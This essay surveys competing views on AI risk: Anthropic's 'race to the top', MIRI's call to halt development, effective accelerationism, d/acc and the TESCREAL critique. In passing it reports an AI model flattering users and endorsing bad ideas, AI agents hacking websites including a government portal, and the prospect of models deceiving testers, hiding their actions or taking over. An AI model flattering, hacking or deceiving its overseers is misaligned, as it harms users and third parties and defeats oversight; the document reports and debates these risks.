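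One defence of such jobs is that a less careful person may take the position if a careful one turns it down. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that job choices put pressure on other companies. He asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that applicants have a reason to praise Anthropic's practices whether or not they care about them. For most jobs, nobody can measure either effect. Richard Ngo, another of McLean's interviewees, thought it made little sense to discuss one person's impact in isolation.

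### Working at the frontier

People who accept differential progress can still disagree about whether to build the most capable systems. Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could hasten the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave careful researchers with outdated models. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside a frontier laboratory, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the period before the most serious dangers arrive, subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints.

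Amodei claims that a careful company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. This applies the test of differential progress to a whole company. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy published safety methods and use responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that it works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

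Amodei's main evidence that the gain outweighs the acceleration is his own experience of recruiting. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, had complained that the company's 2023 statement did not discuss the financial and personal incentives to accelerate, or explain why other laboratories would respond to its safety work. Amodei's account responds to the complaint about other laboratories but does little to answer the one about incentives, though he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Hendrycks and Mazeika had also rejected the argument that a well-intentioned organisation should race ahead. They doubted that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and thought more safety research might reduce risk better even if someone could.

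On this view, a safety organisation can do capabilities research, and the rivals are careless developers and authoritarian states, which Amodei says "we must not allow" to build AI first. Anthropic divides its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". The second develops methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless, and the third checks whether those methods work.

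Anthropic classes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as alignment capabilities research. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Anthropic acknowledges a long debate over whether this was "really" safety research and says that it was, because later safety methods built on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika are more sceptical, arguing that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making models more intelligent. Their checklist for researchers lists "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions" as general capabilities, which includes part of what Anthropic calls alignment.

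### Working independently

Other safety researchers want to influence AI companies without working for them. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, told McLean that the field needed more voices independent of corporate interests, for example in universities. He described its value as "continual horizon scanning and noticing problems that others are missing". He also wanted researchers to be less afraid of criticising companies that do too little for safety.

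Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Cotra hoped that tests would show a trend towards danger several models in advance, so that a company could improve its security and warn the government before building the dangerous one. She also guessed that testing a model's behaviour from outside could provide up to 85% of what was needed. By comparison, she said, researchers had no traction on mechanistic interpretability, the more ambitious project of reverse-engineering a model's internal workings. Evan Hubinger disagreed, as he thought that only interpretability could rule out a model that deceives its testers.

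Independent researchers distinguish mainly between people who answer to an AI company and people who do not, though they can still treat a company's employees as colleagues and accept their results. Their weakness is access, since the company decides what they may examine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. He committed Anthropic to this and asked governments to require it of other companies. Evaluators would have far more to examine, but they could also become dependent on the company's goodwill unless the law guaranteed their access.

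### Stopping the race

MIRI rejects the assumption that careful people can make frontier development safe in time. It says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. MIRI became pessimistic about its existing research in 2020 and turned towards public communication in 2023. In 2025 it drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence and began a research agenda on an "Off Switch".

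That September, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train an AI until it behaves well rather than designing its goals, so it can end up with goals quite different from the ones they wanted. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would take the resources people need to live, even if its developer had excellent intentions, and nobody would get a second attempt.

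Others besides MIRI have called for a stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, signed it. The proposed ban is narrower than MIRI's demand because it would allow work on less powerful systems.

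Supporters of stopping count Anthropic among the accelerators, despite its intentions. thezvi argues that Anthropic races to superintelligence to race to the top, which pushes others into both races. This is a bad trade if, as he believes, Anthropic's safety practices are still far below what is needed. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause, told McLean that the conflict was "just the AGI companies versus everyone else". In March 2026, protesters against the AI race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

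Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he now wants the industry to slow down. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely, which puts the company closer to MIRI than their rivalry suggests. In 2023, Anthropic set out three possibilities: existing safety methods are already nearly sufficient, safety needs a large but feasible effort, or safety is essentially unsolvable. In the last case, it would try to prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the situation were close to that, it might support halting progress while research continued. MIRI believes the world is already in such a situation.

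Anthropic and MIRI disagree partly about what evidence should make a developer stop. Anthropic concedes that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour by today's models cannot show that it is safe to continue, which supports MIRI's position, but MIRI also cannot expect today's models to prove it right. The two also disagree about politics. Bostrom's argument for differential development began from the premise that bans on profitable technologies fail, so people who want a ban must show either that this one could work or that even an imperfect ban would be worth having.

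### How far safety researchers agree

McLean conducted his interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, asking how AI might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent it and what mistakes the field had made. Seven interviewees accepted to some degree the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner found the usual version unconvincing because language models were so good at understanding what people meant. He worried more about someone ordering an AI to do harm. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%. She wanted to accelerate open-source AI so that a small elite would not control the technology, a position that would sound like accelerationism in another group.

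They differed more over remedies:

- Eight emphasised technical solutions, and five of those eight wanted thorough safety tests for frontier models.
- Seven emphasised regulation, while two others were not enthusiastic about it.
- Six named mechanistic interpretability as a promising direction, but two were negative about it.
- Three wanted to slow AI development in some way. Three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported it.

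These figures count the people who raised each point, and those who didn't raise it may still have agreed with it. McLean chose the interviewees partly for diversity of opinion and does not claim that they represent the field. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the numbers probably understate support for stopping. Everyone he asked already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, which makes the disagreement over takeover more striking.

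It also makes AI safety harder to describe as a research programme in Lakatos's sense. Fear of AI escaping human control is a plausible hard core for MIRI and Anthropic, but it is not Belrose's main concern, and Turner rejects the usual reasons for it. All the interviewees thought that advanced AI might permanently damage humanity's prospects and that people should work to prevent this, but that is closer to a shared subject than a shared theory.

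## The accelerationist and capabilities-first account

Most of the safety field's opponents think that slowing AI down is the dangerous choice, and few accept that they are neglecting a danger. They hold this view for different reasons. Effective accelerationists argue from a theory of physics and markets, while capabilities-first researchers argue from what has worked in their laboratories. The politicians and lobbyists who took up the cause in 2025 and 2026 talk mainly about China, growth and censorship.

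### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several people replied asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos and three other pseudonymous authors explained it in a newsletter. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

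The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) parodies effective altruism (EA). "Accelerationism" is associated with the philosopher Nick Land, who sees capitalism as a force that remakes society on its own. In diyhpl.us' transcript *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the founders bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on the "hallmonitor complex" of people who seek to control others' lives. So e/acc defined itself against the safety field from the start. One supporter, in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, nevertheless thought e/acc was about everything the Extropians used to discuss on their mailing lists, where Yudkowsky himself had once urged haste.

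Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In outline:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture and use up more of it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life, evolution and intelligence are increasingly effective ways of doing so.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Markets direct resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
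4. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, and people should help to bring them about.

The physics supports a weaker claim. By the theorem behind the first step, a process that produces entropy σ, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, is *e*^σ times as likely as its own reversal. That explains why a smashed cup does not reassemble itself. The theorem does not imply that whichever of two different futures consumes more energy is more likely, because that future may also be very hard to reach.

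Even if the universe favoured such futures, they might not be good. A reader commenting under the *Notes* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. A participant in the EA Forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that accelerationists answer this objection by saying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. But an inevitable outcome would hardly need a movement to promote it, and if the outcome isn't inevitable, accelerationists still have to explain why people should want it.

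Their case against central control is better, and it does not depend on thermodynamics. Verdon argues that regulators have poor information about a complex society, that this information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt person at the top can ruin the whole system. Regulators also tend to make what they control more alike. Here he uses Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, which links how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half of a population leave one descendant each and half leave three, so the average is two. If the young resemble their parents, three-quarters of the next generation belong to the more fertile type, and the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two descendants, the average would have stayed at two. Verdon infers that a civilisation should let many people try many different things.

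Safety researchers can accept the theorem and still reject the conclusion. Selection improves a population by eliminating some of its members. An economy can survive this because other companies remain when one fails, but there is only one humanity. Fitness also measures only how well something spreads. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks started from competition between AI systems, much as Verdon does, and concluded that this competition would favour selfish systems that gradually displace people.

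Verdon considers the risk of extinction from AI negligible. He expects competition among many AI systems to keep them useful, and in the *Notes* he adds that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones. He also has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A future in which conscious machines replace people might therefore not be a catastrophe to him, so his disagreement with the safety field is partly about values, not only probabilities.

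A commenter on the forum post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks it is unfair to conclude that Verdon would accept murderous AI. The commenter says Verdon does not expect that outcome because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter also says the real dispute is whether markets align AI by themselves. The first point repeats the mistake Yudkowsky found in his own early reasoning, since an outcome can be bad and happen anyway. The second point is stronger. Customers will stop paying for an AI system that harms them if they notice the harm and have an alternative. They have much less reason to stop if the harm falls on strangers, or if the system behaves well until it is too powerful to replace.

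### Growth and the cost of delay

The investor Marc Andreessen made these ideas famous with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists Beff Jezos first among its "patron saints" and argues that "everything good is downstream of growth". Andreessen recognises only three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that lasting growth has to come from technology, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1.

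On this view, anyone who delays AI deprives everyone else of its benefits. Andreessen writes that any deceleration "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

The safety field does not deny that delay is harmful. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that every year without advanced technology wastes an enormous number of possible future lives. He added that extinction would waste all of them, so reducing its probability by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Accelerationists may reasonably distrust a conclusion that relies so heavily on people who do not exist yet.

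But the argument also works for people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, so that a one-year delay would lose 20 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should never accept the delay, but someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept it if it removes more than a fortieth of that risk. Andreessen's moral argument therefore depends on his estimate of the risk, and on whether anyone would use the extra time well.

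A few months earlier, Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) had defended a very low estimate. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He argued that it has no goals because it did not evolve to fight for survival. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the essay, pointed out that Andreessen had just promised every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor. Andreessen apparently attributes character to AI only when that character is good. The safety argument does not depend on AI being alive. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without any will to live, and Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it pursues its goal in much the same way.

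Andreessen also asked what testable hypothesis the safety field has and what would falsify it, which is harder to answer. Researchers can test whether a particular model deceives its users or evades its controls, but Anthropic concedes that warnings about much more powerful systems may be impossible to test in time. Andreessen's assurance that such systems will stay under control may also be impossible to test in time.

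### Why capabilities-first researchers expect safety to follow

Capabilities-first researchers argue from the history of their field. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that general methods that use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while many researchers had been trying to program an understanding of chess. Learning systems later outperformed systems built on human knowledge in speech recognition and vision. Sutton argued that this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving.

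In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI then measured how dependable this improvement is. They studied a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. With enough data and training, the loss was proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces the loss by only about 16%, but the same pattern held across models of vastly different sizes. Larger models also acquired skills that nobody had programmed, such as translation.

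A researcher who takes this history seriously may expect safety to follow the same pattern. Rules written for today's model may be as useless for later ones as the chess rules were, while a more capable model will better understand what people want. The safety field usually answers that understanding what people want is different from acting on it.

Capabilities-first researchers can reply that companies have to close that gap to sell anything. When OpenAI trained models on people's ratings in 2022, its reviewers preferred the answers of one such model, with 1.3 billion adjustable values, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At least by these reviewers' judgment, alignment improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, so a company that cared only about money would still pay for it.

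But customers would be paying for answers they like, which are not always good. Commercial pressure helped to produce this fault in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and that the update had done well in trials with users.

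OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which supports another capabilities-first claim, that developers learn safety by releasing systems and watching what happens. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company explained that it had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and expected to learn something from each one about the next. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a related argument to the BBC in 2023. He argued that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because it hadn't been invented yet, but engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. LeCun considers language models a dead end, so his argument doesn't depend on faith in scaling them.

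Learning from deployment works when failures are visible, survivable and similar to those of the next system, as they were with turbojets. The flattery problem met these conditions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked into websites in 2026, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories reported similar incidents. Engineers can learn from those failures too, but this time the harm reached people who had not chosen to use the product, and a more capable agent might have hidden what it was doing.

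### "Doomers", "decels" and bootleggers

Accelerationists also do boundary work. They call safety researchers "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. The investor Lonsdale describes e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements", and Andreessen lists "existential risk" and "de-growth" among the ideas he opposes. Both men group people who want a smaller economy with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who hope for an enormous one. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is boundary work in Gieryn's original sense, because it places the safety field outside science.

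Andreessen's charge of regulatory capture has had more influence on policy. Fortune (2023) explains capture as wealthy companies designing rules that only they can meet. Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's account of Prohibition, which "Baptists" supported out of conviction and "bootleggers" profited from. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are AI executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and who usually get what they want. He adds that safety experts are "paid to be doomers". *The Precautionary Empire*, published by his firm a16z, later extended the charge to advocacy groups.

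The general mechanism is real, and critics had reason to suspect it in 2023, when Altman proposed licences for AI systems above a certain capability. But in May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI was much larger by then, so a bootlegger in its position should have wanted licences even more. Regulators can also write rules that burden large companies most. California's 2025 safety law, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

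The evidence about paid doomers is weaker. When Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links, he found researchers already working at Stanford who had studied the benefits and dangers of AI. Under Bloor's symmetry principle, Andreessen's interests need the same scrutiny, since his firm invests in companies that would have to follow the rules. Neither side's income shows whether AI is dangerous, and Andreessen admits as much when he says the Baptists' arguments deserve consideration on their merits.

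### The political case against slowing down

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also asked whether safety rules that a large company requests would benefit the public or the company. In June the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said and accused him of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied believing this. In October David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

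The companies were less united against slowing down by September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk all supported a slower pace. Altman described AI development as "walking a narrow middle path", according to ABC News' *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). Trump rejected their proposal within days. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen, as Duster (2026) reports in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. The next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also said all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

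Andreessen and Greg Brockman, Altman's deputy, were meanwhile funding Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 and wants light federal rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists Lonsdale among its donors and reports that Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September. Zac Moffatt, one of the fund's leaders, sounded much more moderate than Verdon when he spoke of "embracing innovation" and "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities" in a statement to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

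Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, while Public First, which Amodei and other safety advocates support, spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. That comparison overstates Leading the Future's influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The fund did help defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a primary. But two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, and the Democrats, many of whom had promised tighter rules, won Congress.

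Sacks, who had left his post in March, predicted on 7 November that Democrats would require federal approval for advanced models. He thought this would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Sacks shares Verdon's fear of central control but expresses it in partisan terms. Some proposals do come close to the approval system he describes. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants an agency that can block releases and order shutdowns. Supporters would answer that a regulator can test a model for dangerous abilities without judging its opinions, although a law would have to keep those tasks separate.

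The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* reports that Trump said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" in a post after the election. He then told CBS that he had nothing against guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" and opposed "globalist regulation" or anything that would "stifle" it. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as saying "robust" instead of "globalist", which would make his opposition to regulation much broader.

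Trump's government has sometimes restricted AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. Because the company could not check citizenship, it blocked everyone. Under Verdon's theory, that intervention would be wrong. Trump's position is closer to Andreessen's at the end of *Why AI Will Save the World*, which calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Many people in the safety field share the worry about China, but they add that winning a race is worth little if the winner cannot control its AI, and that China would face the same problem.

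### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an intermediate position called d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done immense good and that delaying it usually costs lives. He makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which could replace humans as the most powerful species on Earth.

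Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He compares them to the mountains that helped Switzerland stay independent. His examples include air filters and vaccines against pandemics, software that is harder to hack, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. This is Bostrom's differential development, but Buterin also distrusts anyone who would direct it. He fears an AI monopoly as well as losing control of AI, and he found some support for this in nine online polls of his followers and other groups. In each poll, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it.

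The main difficulty is deciding which technologies are defensive. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether attacker or defender, and a vaccine laboratory needs much of the same knowledge as a bioweapons laboratory. Better defences also take years to spread, and Buterin himself thinks superintelligence might arrive within a few years.

In a January 2025 sequel, he therefore suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The bodies would have to approve every chip or none, so that they could not favour one company or country.

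## The critics' account of a shared tradition

The philosopher Émile Torres puts Buterin, Andreessen and Yudkowsky in the same movement, even though they disagree about how fast people should build AI. Torres argued in a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that accelerationists and "doomers" both hope superintelligent AI will bring abundance, immortality and a civilisation spread among the stars, but disagree about whether it would kill everyone first.

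Torres coined a name for the movement, TESCREAL, while working with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had lost her job at Google over a paper on the risks of large language models. The letters stand for:

- Transhumanism and Extropianism, the movements behind the mailing list where Yudkowsky published his plan.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is coming and will transform the world.
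- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expects people to merge with machines.
- Rationalism, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to reason better.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top moral priority.

### The argument step by step

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They read the writings of leading figures, collected reporting on money and personal connections, and compared both with histories of eugenics. In outline, following the summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that:

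1. Eugenicists from Francis Galton onwards wanted to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children.
2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. A second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within one generation.
3. The other six movements are closely connected to transhumanism and share many of their members and donors.
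4. All of them imagine a future in which AGI brings either utopia or doom.
5. People with these beliefs founded or funded much of the effort to build AGI.
6. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so the race to AGI produces unsafe products. Marginalised groups suffer most, while companies use the language of safety to avoid responsibility.

Writing about *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, Gebru and Torres describe the goal of AGI as "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They conclude that researchers should build systems with well-defined purposes instead.

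The argument combines three claims about the safety field and its accelerationist opponents: that they have common ancestors, that they share beliefs today, and that eugenics taints them both. The sixth step does not depend on any of them. Engineers can test a program that only reads X-rays on a large set of X-rays, but they cannot test a chatbot the same way because they cannot list everything people will ask it to do.

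### Common ancestry

A claim about ancestry needs documents showing who worked together, who paid, and who took ideas from whom, and these exist for the founders. The mailing lists and the Singularity Summit connect them, and Torres points out in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel and gave him the term AGI. The summit also helped DeepMind get early money from Thiel. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has since called for a ban on superintelligence.

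Torres also makes the stronger claim that nobody can fully explain the race to superintelligence without all seven movements. Personal ties alone do not establish this. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, already hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, and the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profit. Anyone who thinks the movements were necessary has to explain why profit and scientific ambition would not have been enough.

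Longtermism as a movement can also hardly have launched DeepMind, the first of the AGI laboratories. DeepMind started in 2010, and Torres traces longtermism to effective altruists in the early 2010s. Bostrom had published similar ideas in 2003, however, and longtermism may have influenced later companies.

### Common beliefs

Showing that two groups share beliefs today requires finding out what their members think, and the result depends on who counts as a member. Torres has used several definitions. In the Truthdig article, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". In the later defence of the acronym, Torres says a TESCREAList must want to create a new posthuman species, either by transforming people or by building machines to succeed them.

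Someone who goes to rationalist meetings, gives money to malaria charities and has no wish for posthumans is a TESCREAList by the second definition but not by the third. The third makes the claim of a shared vision nearly true by definition, so the question is how many people in the safety field meet it. Torres says nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A commenter on *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* guesses 5–10% of adults there and less than 20% of technology workers. Neither offers a survey, and even a good survey of Silicon Valley would leave out safety researchers in British government or Canadian universities.

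Torres's best example is a comparison of Yudkowsky with Verdon, the founder of e/acc. Both would like superintelligent minds to spread through the galaxy. Yudkowsky has said that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. According to Torres, the only significant difference is that Yudkowsky wants the machines to adopt human values, and so wants to wait until someone knows how to achieve this.

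That difference determines whether people should build superintelligence now and, if Yudkowsky is right, whether eight billion people survive. A government deciding whether to ban the technology would get opposite advice from the two men, though the difference may look small to someone who objects to any posthuman future.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts a weaker version of the claim. Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to Democrats and Republicans, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree on almost everything, including voting and free speech. The two men likewise share the assumptions that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it. Brennan thinks the acronym can help outsiders notice such assumptions, but that it is a mistake to attribute every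 assumption behind a debate to everyone in it, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

One can also test which beliefs the safety field needs by asking whether the case for its work holds without them. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, still accepts the longtermist case for it but no longer likes to use it in public. He explains in Häggström (2024), *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, that people can care about AI killing them and their families without caring about trillions of future lives. So longtermism is not part of the field's hard core in Lakatos's sense, although it helped to recruit many of the field's members. It is harder to make the case without the belief that AI could become extremely powerful, which accelerationists share.

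### The charge of eugenics

The historical link between eugenics and transhumanism is well documented. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. More recently, Bostrom's list of existential risks included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, and he once sent a racist email to the Extropians list. Truthdig reports that he later apologised for using a slur in it but did not withdraw its claim about race and intelligence. The article also cites a former effective altruist who said leaders had tested a scheme for ranking members that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

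This is serious evidence against the people concerned. Extending it to the whole safety field would require showing that such attitudes are more common there than in comparable professions, and that they affect the research. Quotations from leading figures cannot show that an attitude is unusually common, because nobody has collected equivalent quotations from, say, chip designers or economists.

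Gebru and Torres also blame these attitudes for AI systems that harm marginalised groups. But two of the best-known cases, both cited in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), involve narrow products rather than attempts at AGI. The error rates of face-analysis software varied by race and sex, and a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. However, researchers could discover these faults because each program had a definite task, which supports the advice to build well-scoped systems.

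The related book *Disabling Intelligences* makes the charge against the technology itself. It argues that AI systems act as engines of discrimination, according to Quinn's (2026) essay of the same name. Researchers can check that claim by examining what the systems do, whatever their makers believe.

### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but other chemists could test the structure, and it explained their results.

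Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", pioneered correlation and regression partly to study heredity. Researchers in AI ethics now use regression to check whether software treats racial groups differently. If an origin in eugenics discredited an idea, it would discredit some of the best tools for detecting discrimination.

If nobody has re-examined a belief, its origin can still be evidence. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, then raises this to 40% after learning that everyone at a transhumanist conference expects it. Later the investor discovers that these people would have expected it whatever the evidence, because they hope AGI will save them from dying. Their agreement is equally likely whether or not AGI is near, so it isn't evidence either way. The estimate should go back to 10%, but not fall to zero, because losing a reason to believe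 something doesn't show that it is false.

Some of the field's inherited beliefs meet this standard better than others. Yudkowsky re-examined his belief that a superintelligence would be good, and rejected it. The belief that machines could far surpass people now has supporting arguments that do not rely on wanting to become posthuman. Häggström, for example, argues that evolution produced the human brain by a crude search through small changes, and that it would be bizarre if this search had found the best possible design.

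The critics have a stronger case against treating intelligence as a single scale. Gebru and Torres trace the movement's preoccupation with IQ to the first eugenicists, and much talk of "superintelligence" assumes that minds can be ranked from lower to higher. Häggström does not assume this, since he calls intelligence high-dimensional and says he is smarter than GPT-4 in some respects and less smart in others. But anyone who predicts a takeover from a rising score on one scale is relying on an assumption that needs its own evidence.

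Häggström, in turn, speculates about why AI ethicists reject the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk. He looks for psychological reasons because he thinks they rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments. He suggests that they may have repeated jokes about the *Terminator* films until they believed them. Their politics may also make it hard for them to think about a danger that threatens privileged and marginalised people equally, and AI safety's connections to longtermism may put them off. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay, and even if he is right, the ethicists could still be right about AI.

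### People who came later

Another objection is that most people in the field today never belonged to the older movements. This is certainly true of some of its most prominent members, such as Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in neural networks and began warning about extinction late in their careers. The grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference were also meant to attract academics with no transhumanist past. But I know of no reliable count of how many safety researchers have ties to each movement.

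According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres reply that the ideologies drive the race even though many people working on AGI do not share them. This could be true. A graduate student with no interest in the far future may take a grant to study a problem that a longtermist donor chose. But the critics need evidence about how donors influence research, and a list of who knew whom in the 1990s doesn't provide it. If scientists such as Hinton came to fear AI by a different route, that is also some evidence that the fear does not depend on the tradition.

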